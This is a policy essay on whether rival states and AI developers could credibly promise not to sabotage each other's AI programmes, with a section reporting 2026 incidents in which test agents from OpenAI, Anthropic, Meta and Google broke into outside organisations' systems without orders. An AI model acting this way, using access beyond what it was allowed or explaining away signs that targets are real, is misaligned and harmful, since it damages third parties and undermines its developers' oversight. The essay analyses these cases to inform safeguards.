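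Five cases cannot establish what causes restraint. They differ in more ways than there are cases, so almost any pattern in the table could be a coincidence. The two longest-lasting promises were between states with nuclear weapons and concerned things closely tied to those weapons, which alone might explain the restraint. The selection is also skewed towards famous promises, so it may leave out secret ones that worked and others that failed quietly.

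Subject to that warning, the most obvious difference is how easily the victim could see a breach. Anyone would notice a bombed reactor or a rocket hitting a town, and a dead satellite would at least be investigated, but a company may never learn that someone has copied its designs. Some attacks on AI programmes would also be easier to notice than others. A promise not to bomb data centres would resemble the one on nuclear sites, while a promise not to sabotage training runs by hacking would be more like the 2015 commitment.

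In the longest-lasting cases, each side also had the same kind of thing at risk. India and Pakistan could each hit the other's reactors. By contrast, American companies had far more secrets worth stealing than Chinese companies did in 2015, and Biden's list contained only American sectors. It is encouraging that the United States and China both have large AI data centres, though attacks on these would not hurt the two countries equally.

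The attacker's potential gain seems to matter even more. Destroying a reactor could spread radiation and start a wider war, while stealing designs can save a company years of research. An attack on an AI programme would spread no radiation, and if it delayed a rival close to a decisive lead, the attacker might think the gain larger than any in these five cases.

Regular contact may have helped. The yearly lists, the commission on satellites and the group at Naqoura all gave officials a way to raise a suspicion before acting on it. The American and Chinese governments could use their new AI talks for the same purpose. But Obama and Xi also set up regular talks, which did not stop the thefts from resuming.

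The promises that lasted longest were narrow. They let India and Pakistan go on building nuclear weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union go on spying. An understanding not to attack AI programmes would also be narrow, but that would help less if either government relied on the threat of sabotage to hold the other back. That government would be asked to give up a threat it depended on, as Pakistan was when India asked it to stop threatening cities.

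Both of the longest-lasting promises became legally binding, which seems discouraging for an unwritten understanding, but each began without a treaty. Gandhi and Zia's spoken pledge held for three years before anyone signed it, and the tacit tolerance of spy satellites held for about nine. Perhaps governments accept a binding text once restraint already suits them. The informal nuclear reductions of 1991 also went furthest where both sides already wanted them.

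The 1985 pledge is the closest match to an AI race, because India promised not to attack a programme that was about to produce a bomb. But India had already tested a nuclear device in 1974, so it was allowing a weaker rival to catch up. A country trailing in AI would have to agree not to attack the leader even as the leader pulled further ahead, and no country agreed to that in any of the five promises.

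## How would each side tell an attack from an accident, and show restraint?

Suppose a training run fails at Borea's main AI data centre, a week after a quarrel with Arden. Borea's engineers would probably look for a mistake first, but a criminal, a runaway AI agent or a foreign government could cause a similar failure.

| What Borea sees | Error | Crime | Runaway AI agent | Foreign state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
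| A failed training run | A bug or a faulty chip spoils the calculations | Extortionists lock the saved copies of the model | An agent takes over the chips for a task of its own | Hackers make small changes to the calculations |
| A power cut | A technician sets a switch wrongly | Thieves steal copper cable | An agent told to save electricity shuts off a supply line | Hackers open the circuit breakers at a substation |
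| Corrupted data | A disk fails during copying | A blackmailer alters files and demands payment | An agent rewrites files in order to pass a test | Spies slip misleading examples into the training data |

The causes can also overlap. A government may hire criminals, and a small theft can do great damage if a neglected backup generator fails to start. An AI agent's behaviour is especially hard to interpret. If Borea traced an intrusion to an agent running in Arden, it still wouldn't know whether anyone there had ordered the attack.

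### From a broken machine to an accusation

Investigators first check the ordinary explanations. They save the system logs, repeat the failed calculation on other chips and ask which employees and contractors made changes in the days before the failure. If they find an intruder, they work out how the intruder got in, collect the code used and list the servers it contacted. They then compare this evidence with earlier break-ins, because hacking groups often reuse code and rent servers from the same companies.

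Such clues can mislead. Malware that disrupted the opening of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained false signs that North Korean hackers had written it, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Investigators usually need further evidence, such as an intercepted message or an informer's account, to connect a group of hackers with the government that directs it.

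Political leaders then have to decide how sure they must be, whom to blame and whether to blame them publicly. The Hacker News' *China-Linked APT41 Hackers Target U.S. Trade Officials Amid 2025 Negotiations* (2025) describes a US House committee that blamed the Chinese state for a series of fraudulent emails, citing the emails' "targeting, timing, and methods" and the agreement of outside experts. The Chinese embassy objected to "smearing others without solid evidence". The committee's reasons justify suspicion, but a third country that wanted China to be blamed could have imitated the targeting, timing and methods.

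A government may have better evidence that it can't publish without revealing how it got it. When the United States blamed North Korea for hacking Sony Pictures in 2014, some security experts found the published evidence thin. The New York Times later reported that American spies had been inside North Korean networks for years. Publishing what they had seen could have helped North Korea find and remove them. Borea would face the same problem if it learned of an attack by reading Arden's messages. If it announced its conclusion without the evidence, Arden could easily deny it. Borea could instead show a little of the evidence privately to Arden or to allies.

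China makes similar accusations. HuffPost Greece reports that China accused the US National Security Agency (NSA) of breaking into the centre that keeps China's official time, where, China said, an attack could have disrupted communications, finance and electricity. The American embassy did not directly address the claim but called China the most active and persistent cyber threat to the United States.

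### Nobody can prove that a network is clean

Intruders can stay hidden for a long time. Economx's *Kína rést talált a pajzson, szabotálni akarta Amerikát* reports, citing American and Canadian agencies, that hackers allegedly linked to China entered one company's network in April 2024 and still had access in September 2025. A check that found nothing during those 17 months would not have meant the network was safe.

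Suppose Borea thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Arden has hidden access to Borea's training cluster, and that a search would find such access 80 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, there is still about a 17 per cent chance that Arden has access. Searching again with the same tools may not help much, because they would probably miss whatever they missed the first time.

Arden couldn't prove that it had given up its hidden access either. It could give Borea a list of its implants, the hidden programs that let its hackers back in, and Borea could check that each was where Arden said, but not that the list was complete. Arden might open its hacking agency to Borean inspectors, but that would expose its operations against every other country. Even a truthful statement that Arden had no access could become false the next day if its hackers discovered a new flaw. A non-attack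 understanding could forbid hidden access, but neither government could confirm that the other had given it up.

### The American outages of November 2026

In November 2026, the United States had to judge whether a cluster of failures was caused by attacks or accidents. The table is based on International Business Times UK's *Cyberattacks and Outages in November* and Protos (2026), which also list smaller incidents.

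| Date in November | What failed | What the operator said |
|---|---|---|
| 12–13 | Microsoft email and related services, for almost 24 hours | A dormant software defect disabled servers |
| 13 | Departures from all American airports, for more than four hours | A flood of data overwhelmed old equipment during router work |
| 13–14 | Workday, which companies use for payroll and staff records | A problem with a disaster-recovery system left data inconsistent |
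| 16 | United Airlines departures, for about 100 minutes | No sign of hacking |
| 16 | Transactions at JPMorgan Chase | A software bug |
| 17 | Apple's iCloud and Apple Pay | An internal update |
| 17 | An internal network at the NSA | Scheduled maintenance |

Microsoft's outage had several causes, each harmless on its own. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), some servers were already offline for maintenance, the rest had taken on extra traffic from Teams, and North American use was at its peak. The remaining servers could have coped if they had not had a defect. It had been spreading through the servers since July without causing trouble, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026). Engineers took about three hours to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers, not a surge in traffic. Microsoft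 ruled out a cyberattack.

The flight stoppage was harder to explain. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control, found no indication of a cyberattack, but the companies involved disagreed about the cause. Hanson (2026), in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, reports that the contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The router's maker said its device had worked as the installer configured it.

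The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a technician had forced the installation through without knowing that a fibre-optic line was faulty. The technician's company had tried and failed to install the equipment at the same site on 21 October, according to Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026). On 2 December the transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, put more weight on the router's configuration and called the failure "our vendor's error", as Scripps News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed* reports. Nineteen days after the outage, L3Harris had still not given his department the logs, according to AVweb's *Duffy Grilled Over Nationwide Ground Stop*.

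These accounts may describe parts of the same chain of events, and everyone involved had some reason to blame someone else. But they show how long an explanation can take even when the government can question the contractor. Arden's government would have no power to question a company in Borea.

Senior officials told Congress on 18 November that they had found no sign of an attack. The Straits Times' *‘Malicious’ activity not behind US tech outages, say security officials* quotes the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, calling the failures "separate service outages associated with maintenance and technical changes". The homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, was "98% confident" that foreign adversaries were not responsible. But The Daily Beast's *Fox Host Unravels With Bizarre Series of Outage Conspiracies* reports that he also passed on an unnamed technology expert's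 theory that "super intelligence" was to blame.

Some politicians were unconvinced by the official explanation. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, found the timing "too coincidental" and asked for a team of intelligence professionals to challenge it, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). The Rio Times' *Rubio Sees No Evidence of US Outage Hack* (2026) reports that Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, said Americans felt they were not hearing the whole story. It was reasonable to ask for an investigation when most of the operators had not yet published one, though neither man's doubts are evidence of an attack.

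The failures may have been less unusual than they looked. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that Rob Karas, an official at the US cybersecurity agency CISA, compared that week's network outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit". econjared argues in *All Those Glitches and the Law of Truly Large Numbers* that with so many banks, airlines and technology companies, several will sometimes fail in the same week by chance, but cautions that this assumes the failures are independent.

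The outages may have had a common cause other than an attack. Officials said that organisations were hurrying to repair newly discovered security flaws, and that such repairs can break old systems. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was "fairly confident" of this explanation but said there was no definitive proof, according to WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*. The explanation fits the NSA's failure, which Clayton linked to security repairs, but fits the two largest failures less well, since Microsoft's defect dated from July and the FAA's contractor was replacing old copper lines.

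### How the same week could look in a crisis

KSL's *Trump seeks to show strength in China* describes how the outages overshadowed President Trump's trip to China, where he landed on 18 November. Had the two countries been close to war, an American analyst could have presented the same facts as a campaign against American AI and the NSA, which might detect such a campaign. Microsoft's failure had disrupted the connections between its services and the AI tools of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. Amazon's cloud had problems on 15 November, Anthropic's models had an unusual number of errors the next day, and then an NSA network went down.

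The analyst would also have found real break-ins that week. Intruders got into an internal system at Bitrise, which serves software developers, and planted malicious code on websites through a company called Optimizely. No evidence links these break-ins to the outages, but in a crisis an investigator might well have connected them.

Fear can change an analyst's conclusion from the same evidence, even if the analyst reasons correctly. Suppose that in calm times a coordinated attack occurs in one week out of 1,000 and always causes a cluster of failures, and that a similar cluster occurs by accident in one out of every 50 weeks without an attack. An analyst who sees a cluster should put the chance of an attack at about 5 per cent. But if a crisis has already convinced the analyst that the chance of an attack that week is one in ten, the analyst should raise that estimate to about 85 per cent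 after seeing the same cluster.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why Karas's comparison matters. If harmless clusters happen in one week out of ten, the crisis figure falls to about 53 per cent. Arden and Borea would each benefit from collecting such figures for their own AI data centres before a crisis. A state could also mistake an attack for an accident. A rival that wanted to sabotage its AI could wait for a week full of ordinary failures, when the victim would be more likely to believe that one more was accidental.

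### Judging a rival's progress

A government can also mistake ordinary AI development for a bid for dominance. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a critique of MAIM, argues that the United States and China would struggle to judge each other's progress for four reasons.

Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to count, but they are poor measures of an AI programme's progress because better algorithms, model designs and uses of data may matter as much. The release of DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 surprised American policymakers, partly because its Chinese developer had spent much less than its American competitors. Chips still have some use as a measure, since R1 needed a large amount of computing power.

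A laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before foreign spies understood what had happened. A government that fears this may attack on weak evidence instead of waiting for better information.

At least a dozen American laboratories were developing frontier models in 2025, some at several sites. Chinese laboratories publish more of their models, which helps outsiders, but are probably harder to infiltrate.

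Each country would need spies to follow the other's progress, but those spies could also steal methods that would speed up their own country's work. The country being spied on would have reason to hide more, or to spread false information that made its programme look less advanced.

Because of these problems, American officials might see China stockpiling chips and fear a race to superintelligence, when China was only preparing a national cloud service. They might also overlook a real breakthrough, and their fear of doing so could make them suspicious even when they saw nothing unusual.

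A false alarm could end restraint. In the earlier example, waiting became worse for Borea than attacking Arden's programme once Borea put the chance of domination above 70 per cent. If Borea believed the chance was 60 per cent and then misread a delivery of chips, it might raise its estimate to 75 per cent and attack, although Arden had done nothing new.

The observability problem is more serious for MAIM than for an unconditional promise not to attack. Under MAIM, Borea must measure Arden's progress to know when to carry out its threat. Borea could keep an unconditional promise without knowing how advanced Arden's AI was, but it might not want to if it feared that the AI was dangerously advanced.

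### Which signals would be believable?

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), describes two kinds of costly signal. A leader can tie her hands by arranging to suffer a penalty if she breaks her word, such as the anger of her voters. Or she can sink costs, which means bearing them at once, whatever she does later, as when she sends troops to a border. A signal that does neither is as easy for an insincere leader to send as for a sincere one. Fearon was mainly explaining how leaders make threats believable, but the distinction is useful for promises too.

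Sinking costs can be a poor way to show that a promise of restraint is sincere. Suppose being trusted is worth 10 to an honest Borea but 30 to a Borea that plans to attack, because a trusting Arden would be easier to surprise. If Borea had to spend 20 to win Arden's trust, only the dishonest government would do so. A penalty of 40 for attacking would instead leave the honest government no worse off, and would deter the dishonest one if Arden were sure to identify it as the attacker. If Arden had only an even chance of identifying it, the expected penalty would fall to 20 and the attack would be worthwhile again.

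A public pledge constrains a government, but only weakly. It works best when a leader makes it in person and names the forbidden acts, so that a breach would be embarrassing. Because it depends on breaches being exposed, it would do little to prevent covert sabotage.

A list of protected sites would make a pledge more precise. If Borea bombed a site on Arden's list, it could not claim to have mistaken it for an ordinary warehouse. But the list would also help an attacker. Although satellites can already find large data centres, they cannot easily show which one is training the most advanced model or which substation it depends on. Arden could reduce the danger by listing only large, well-known sites and leaving out technical details. Borea might then treat every unlisted site as a legitimate target, unless the two governments agreed otherwise.

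Building data centres away from cities would be a weak signal of restraint. It might be expensive, but it would not show whether the owner intended to attack anyone else. Companies also choose rural sites because land is cheap or power is available. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend remote sites because a strike there would kill fewer people, but that could also make a rival more willing to consider one.

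Giving notice of large training runs could prevent some false alarms. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. Each country could see the other's launches and so tell whether it had given notice, but Borea might never detect a training run that Arden had not announced. A saboteur could also use the notice to time an attack. Arden could reduce that risk by announcing only the month and rough size of a run, or by announcing the run only after it had finished.

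Arden gives up little by removing an implant that Borea has already found, because Borea would soon remove it anyway. Telling Borea about an implant it had not found would be much stronger evidence of restraint. Arden would lose access that may have taken years to get, and would reveal methods that it uses elsewhere. Unlike most sacrifices made to show good intentions, this would also make an attack harder. But Arden might give up its least useful implants and keep the best.

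An incident channel allows a government to deny an attack quickly, but a government that had carried out the attack could deny it too. A denial is more credible if a named official gives it on the record, because later proof of a lie would damage the two governments' other negotiations. It is most credible if it comes with information that the other side can test. In 2016 the Obama administration used an earlier channel, meant for preventing nuclear war, to warn Russia about interfering in the American election, but it is unclear whether the warning changed what Russia did.

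### An invented outage

Suppose Arden and Borea are in the second week of a border crisis. At 02:00 the cooling pumps stop at Borea's largest AI data centre, and the chips switch themselves off. The operators blame the power supply until 05:00, when they find nothing wrong with it. At 06:00 the pumps stop at another site, 300 kilometres away.

At 07:00 Borea's security staff find an implant in the first site's office network. It resembles earlier work by Arden's intelligence agency. They see no sign that it reached the cooling system, but the company that maintains the pumps has not yet sent them the relevant logs. In fact, Arden has only been spying, and the pumps stopped because the company sent out a faulty software update overnight.

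| Time | Without a channel | With a channel |
|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Borea's spy chief tells the president that Arden is probably responsible. She orders her hackers to prepare to shut down Arden's main AI site. | The president hears the same advice and gives the same order. She also has an official ask Arden whether it is disrupting the two sites. |
| 10:00 | Arden notices the hackers testing their access. It expects an attack and prepares one of its own. | Arden denies disrupting the sites and asks about the hackers. Borea says that they have no order to attack, and names the maker of its pumps. |
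| 12:00 | Borea detects Arden's preparations and takes them as a sign of guilt. It stops the cooling at Arden's main site. | Arden finds that one of its own sites received an update for the same pumps. It sends Borea the version number. |
| 14:00 | Arden cuts the power to a Borean data centre in return. The maintenance company then tells Borea that its update may have been faulty. | Borea's engineers install the update on a spare pump, which stops. The president tells her hackers to stand down. |
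| 18:00 | The president learns that Borea probably attacked first. Admitting this would be humiliating, so she keeps the report secret. | Both sites restart with the old software. Borea privately demands that Arden remove its implant. |

The channel prevented an attack here because Arden had information that Borea could test. If Arden had not used the same pumps, it could only have denied involvement, as a guilty government would also have done. Even then, the exchange might have delayed Borea's decision by a few hours, long enough for the maintenance company to find the fault.

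A delay would do Borea little harm in this case, since its chips were already off and it could restart the training run from a saved copy. The president would find it much harder to wait if she thought Arden was about to gain a decisive lead or her hackers would soon lose their access. The two governments could agree beforehand not to retaliate until the victim had examined its contractors' logs. But they would need a deadline, given how long Duffy's department waited for L3Harris's logs.

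## Could AI developers be parties to such an understanding?

AI developers could take on part of a non-attack understanding. They could promise to keep their AI agents under control and to report and repair any damage the agents do to others, but they could not promise that their governments will refrain from sabotage.

The value of a company's promise depends on who receives it. Suppose Alder and Ash are AI developers in one country, Arden, and Birch is a developer in another, Borea. If Alder breaks into Ash's systems, Ash can turn to Arden's police and courts. If Alder breaks into Birch's systems, Borean investigators need Arden's help to question suspects, and Arden may refuse during a crisis. If Alder's agents enter a Borean government network, Borea may blame Arden itself and respond with its own hackers.

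Hacking a competitor is already a crime in most countries, including the United States and China, so a promise by Alder only not to hack Ash or Birch would add little. But these laws usually punish people who mean to break in, and they are hard to apply when a company's agents do so without orders. A pledge could cover such cases by committing the company to take agreed precautions, tell the victim quickly, help it recover and pay for the damage.

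### The intrusions of 2026

In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each acknowledged that their models had entered other organisations' systems during tests or training.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July is the most serious known case. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, got into a customer's application on Modal, another cloud platform, and used four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face found the intrusion and announced it before OpenAI knew that its models were responsible. OpenAI then joined the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to models that could help it strengthen its defences. OpenAI also isolated its tests more thoroughly, paused some training and extended its automated monitoring of models' written reasoning. After a severe alert, staff are now expected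 to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

OpenAI's agents also reached government systems. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) reports that in June an agent entered an Australian portal for health statistics but did not reach personal information. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed this after a call with Sam Altman and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose it. Transluce, a research group that evaluates AI, also found failed attempts on a Canadian government website, but could not confidently trace them to OpenAI.

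In September, OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and introduced a new reporting process (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Its public list had 19 entries by mid-October (Financiarul, *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*). In one, a model took 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website. This was one of two incidents rated critical that OpenAI did not discover or disclose until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

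Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's first announcement. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had entered the systems of three unnamed organisations. Anthropic could reach only two of them at first, and neither had noticed anything. It later found a fourth case and said it had notified everyone affected. It paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says it has since restarted them, and has asked every organisation that tests such models with reduced safeguards to commit to stronger isolation, explicit limits on targets and live monitoring.

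Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 entered the systems of one unnamed company during a security test. Meta learned of this from Irregular, the Israeli firm involved in the test, according to *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz). Meta's statement, quoted in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), promised an investigation and a full account but announced no changes.

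Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems during a security test. Google told the companies and federal authorities, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL’s Gemini Breached Three Real Companies During Cybersecurity Test, Says Report*. Anews' *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test* (2026) reports that Google said nothing publicly until The Wall Street Journal asked, and argued that a case without harm did not need public disclosure. A Google executive said that the company and its testing partner had changed the testing process, according to Komsomolskaya Pravda's *Нейросеть Gemini вышла из-под контроля и взломала три реальные компании*.

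| Developer and those affected | Intrusion | When the developer knew | First public account |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | July | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July, then OpenAI on 21 July |
| OpenAI: Australian health portal | 18 June | Unclear | Australia's prime minister, 24 September |
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic, 30 July |
| Anthropic: fourth case | January | August at the earliest | Anthropic, September |
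| Meta: one company | Unclear | Unclear | The Information, 5 August |
| Google: three companies | May | End of July | The Wall Street Journal, 18 September |

Irregular was involved in the tests behind the Anthropic, Meta and Google cases, and in a separate test in which an OpenAI model entered an unidentified organisation's website. In all of these tests the models had internet access by mistake. A pledge should bind outside testers as well as developers, since otherwise it would leave out a firm connected with all four cases.

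### Attacks that nobody ordered

OpenAI treats the Hugging Face incident as evidence that agents can take "dangerous actions that no human directed". Hugging Face is an AI company, so one developer's agents have already attacked another's systems without orders. A promise that forbade only deliberate sabotage would not have covered that attack.

Suppose Alder's agents get into Birch's training cluster and ruin a training run. If every such event counts as a breach of the understanding, Borea may retaliate for an accident. If anything an agent does without orders is excused, Arden's intelligence agency can sabotage Birch and blame a runaway agent. It would be better to treat the event as an accident only if Alder stopped the agents, told Birch, kept its records and let an outside investigator examine them. A government could still forge the records, but it would have to deceive more people.

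The investigator would need broad access. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Yet in late May one of OpenAI's teams had seen agents using the internet without permission. Anthropic later gave METR eight weeks, which the two can extend, with access to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who are allowed to share confidential information. Birch would want access closer to what Anthropic gave, and might want a say in who investigates, since METR is American.

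Early explanations of an incident can change without anyone having lied. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, and said the models had believed their targets were part of an exercise. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Borea should expect similar corrections from Alder, though each correction would make a suspicious government harder to persuade.

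A deadline for telling victims would also help less than it seems to. Suppose Alder had to notify Birch within 24 hours of discovering an intrusion. Anthropic, which was among the quicker developers to respond, took three days. More seriously, several of the intrusions in the table went undiscovered for weeks or months, and the deadline would not have started until they were discovered. A pledge would therefore need to require developers to look for intrusions, for example by monitoring tests as they run and by searching old records whenever another signatory reports a new kind of incident, as Anthropic did voluntarily.

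Public reporting cannot replace such a duty. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* relies mostly on what companies have published, and cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that existing reporting systems leave out sensitive material that investigators need, such as an agent's reasoning. European reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. A company pledge could explicitly cover unreleased models. Since the records might expose trade secrets or unrepaired security flaws, Alder could give them to an investigator and send Birch only the information Birch needed to repair its systems.

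Compensation would be harder to agree on. Birch could show what it had spent on repairs, but nobody could reliably estimate the value of a lost month in an AI race. A pledge could limit compensation to the cost of repairs and of the computing time needed to repeat the work. Alder could pay first and recover its tester's share later, so that Birch wouldn't have to wait while the two argued about fault.

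### When does a state answer for a company?

A state is not automatically responsible for what its companies do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the usual rules in 2001. A state is responsible for the conduct of its own organs, including its intelligence services. It is also responsible for a company's conduct when the company is exercising governmental powers or acting on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, and when the state later adopts the conduct as its own.

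Control is difficult to prove. In 1986 the International Court of Justice held that arming and financing Nicaraguan rebels did not make the United States responsible for their abuses, because there was no proof that it had controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. On that reasoning, Arden would not be responsible for the actions of Alder's agents merely because it had licensed Alder or bought its models.

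Arden might still be at fault for doing nothing. The same court held in 1949 that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Governments disagree about whether this creates a binding duty in cyberspace. A non-attack understanding could settle the point for AI programmes. If Borea reported that agents running in Arden were inside one of its data centres, Arden would have to order the company to stop them, and would have to tell Borea what it had found.

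Without such a rule, a government's reaction will probably depend on whether it is allied with the developer's home country. Australia is an American ally, and Albanese took up the Australian intrusion with Altman. If an OpenAI agent had entered a Chinese ministry's network, officials in Beijing might well have suspected an American intelligence operation. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing are setting up could carry a company's explanation, but Washington would have to vouch for that explanation.

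Alder cannot bind Arden's intelligence services, because it has no authority over them. An agency could sabotage Birch using a model it had bought from Alder, and Alder might never know. Alder could promise at most not to volunteer its help and to forbid such use in its contracts. Even this could be expensive. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, after the company refused to drop limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. Chinese companies are even less able to refuse, since a 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work.

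A company could also make a promise directly to a foreign government. Alder might tell Borea's government that it will keep its agents out of Borean public systems and report any failure. It might ask Borea to leave its data centres alone in return, but only Arden could retaliate if Borea broke its word. Arden might also object to a company conducting its own diplomacy. An American law of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, although prosecutors have almost never used it.

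### Is distillation an attack?

American developers have a different complaint, that Chinese developers copy their models by distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The White House made its broader accusation that April. China's foreign ministry called it groundless and an attack on the country's progress in AI.

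Anthropic calls these campaigns "distillation attacks", but they reduce its lead without damaging Claude. Theft is a closer description, though not an exact one. The copier never gets the model's weights, only answers that the developer sends to anyone with an account. Using false identities to get around a developer's rules breaks its terms of service and may be fraud, but it is much less clear whether the developer owns the answers. Developers also routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, and companies in other industries study competitors' products without anyone calling it theft. Large-scale distillation through fake accounts therefore looks like unfair and possibly illegal competition.

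A government could justify retaliation by calling distillation an attack. If Washington did so, it could accuse China of breaking a non-attack understanding almost as soon as it began. The text should explicitly exclude distillation, leaving developers free to close accounts, limit answers or sue. American companies may dislike that, since they would be promising restraint towards competitors they accuse of cheating.

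One possible defence against rivals training on a model's answers would come close to sabotage. Suppose Alder suspects that an account belongs to Birch and sends it answers with hidden faults so that Birch's next model fails. Birch had no right to collect the answers, but Alder would be deliberately corrupting Birch's training data. An understanding could allow developers to refuse requests or give less detailed answers, but forbid them from inserting hidden faults meant to do damage.

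### Who could hold companies to their promises?

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the most natural place for American developers to make a pledge to one another. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about security flaws and threats, so a duty to warn one another about runaway agents would be a small addition. But the forum has no Chinese members, depends on its members for money and cannot compel them to disclose anything.

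Embedded evaluators could check whether companies kept such a pledge. These are outside experts who work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and staff. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to the idea in September 2026, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who could see test records as they appeared might have noticed some of the year's intrusions much sooner. But evaluators would need permission to warn the victim even if the developer objected, and a Chinese company would hesitate to admit Americans.

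The White House accord that six American companies signed on 29 September has more political weight. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board. Auditors could easily also ask about intrusions and how quickly the company reported them. However, the accord is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. Foreign companies would also have reason to doubt an auditor accountable under an arrangement run from the White House.

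In its 2018 charter, OpenAI went further than a pledge not to attack rivals. It promised to stop competing with and start assisting any other "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first. The charter suggests "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to qualify, so the promise would not protect the rivals it trusted least, which are the most likely to need protection.

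Competition law limits what rivals can agree on. It should not prevent them from promising to obey hacking laws, and American regulators said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause problems. Exchanging release dates, or agreeing to pause development together, would be much riskier. A joint refusal to deal with a company that broke the pledge might look like a boycott. Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the forum to share evidence of distillation, but withheld some of it because they were unsure what the law allowed. Anthropic asks for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" to coordinate the pace of development, and says that this requires government as well as industry.

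American and Chinese developers could make a pledge by issuing identical public statements, which need no common organisation. The safety commitments that 16 companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 are a precedent. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. But the United States put Zhipu on its export blacklist eight months later, so an American company might need a licence before sending it the technical details of an intrusion.

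## Would a promise not to attack make AI development safer?

A promise not to attack would probably make a war over AI less likely, but it could also let a government or company build dangerous AI without interference. Whether the promise is worthwhile depends on which danger is greater and whether anything besides fear of sabotage would restrain a reckless project.

Barnett and Scher rate several possible futures by the risks they carry. Three of them are relevant here.

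| Future | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries halt dangerous AI together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| Rivals threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Companies develop AI with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |

A non-attack understanding without limits on AI would most resemble the last of these. Compared with threats of sabotage, it has a lower risk of war and a higher risk of losing control of AI. The risk of misuse rises sharply, in large part because Barnett and Scher expect companies to release very capable models for anyone to download, which a promise not to attack would not require. The ratings are also the judgements of two researchers who favour a halt.

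### Wars by mistake

Under MAIM, a government has to judge when a rival's project has become dangerous enough to attack. In a RAND commentary, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr expected each side to watch the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia", and feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

*Against racing to AGI* describes how this might lead to war. Borea starts hiding some of its AI work, and Arden wrongly concludes that Borea is training its most advanced system at a particular data centre. Arden then considers firing missiles at the building to show that its threats are serious. The paper adds that MAIM works only if leaders on both sides already believe in it. A president who had never heard that automated AI research might provoke an attack would not be deterred.

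If Borea had promised not to attack, its armed forces would have less need for plans to strike Arden's data centres at short notice, and a mistaken report would be less likely to start a war. Some danger would remain, because Borea might still be afraid of Arden's AI.

Mazarr also thinks that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. In his view, peace held during the Cold War because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation, whereas MAIM requires each side to stay ready to strike first. He adds that a country could block an attack if it reached superintelligence before its rival attacked. If he is right, the threat of sabotage might lead a country to develop AI faster.

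### Secrecy and safety talks

A developer that did not fear sabotage would have less reason to bury its data centres or hide what it was building. Outsiders could then notice careless work sooner. But it would still have to guard against theft, so it would probably keep much of its security.

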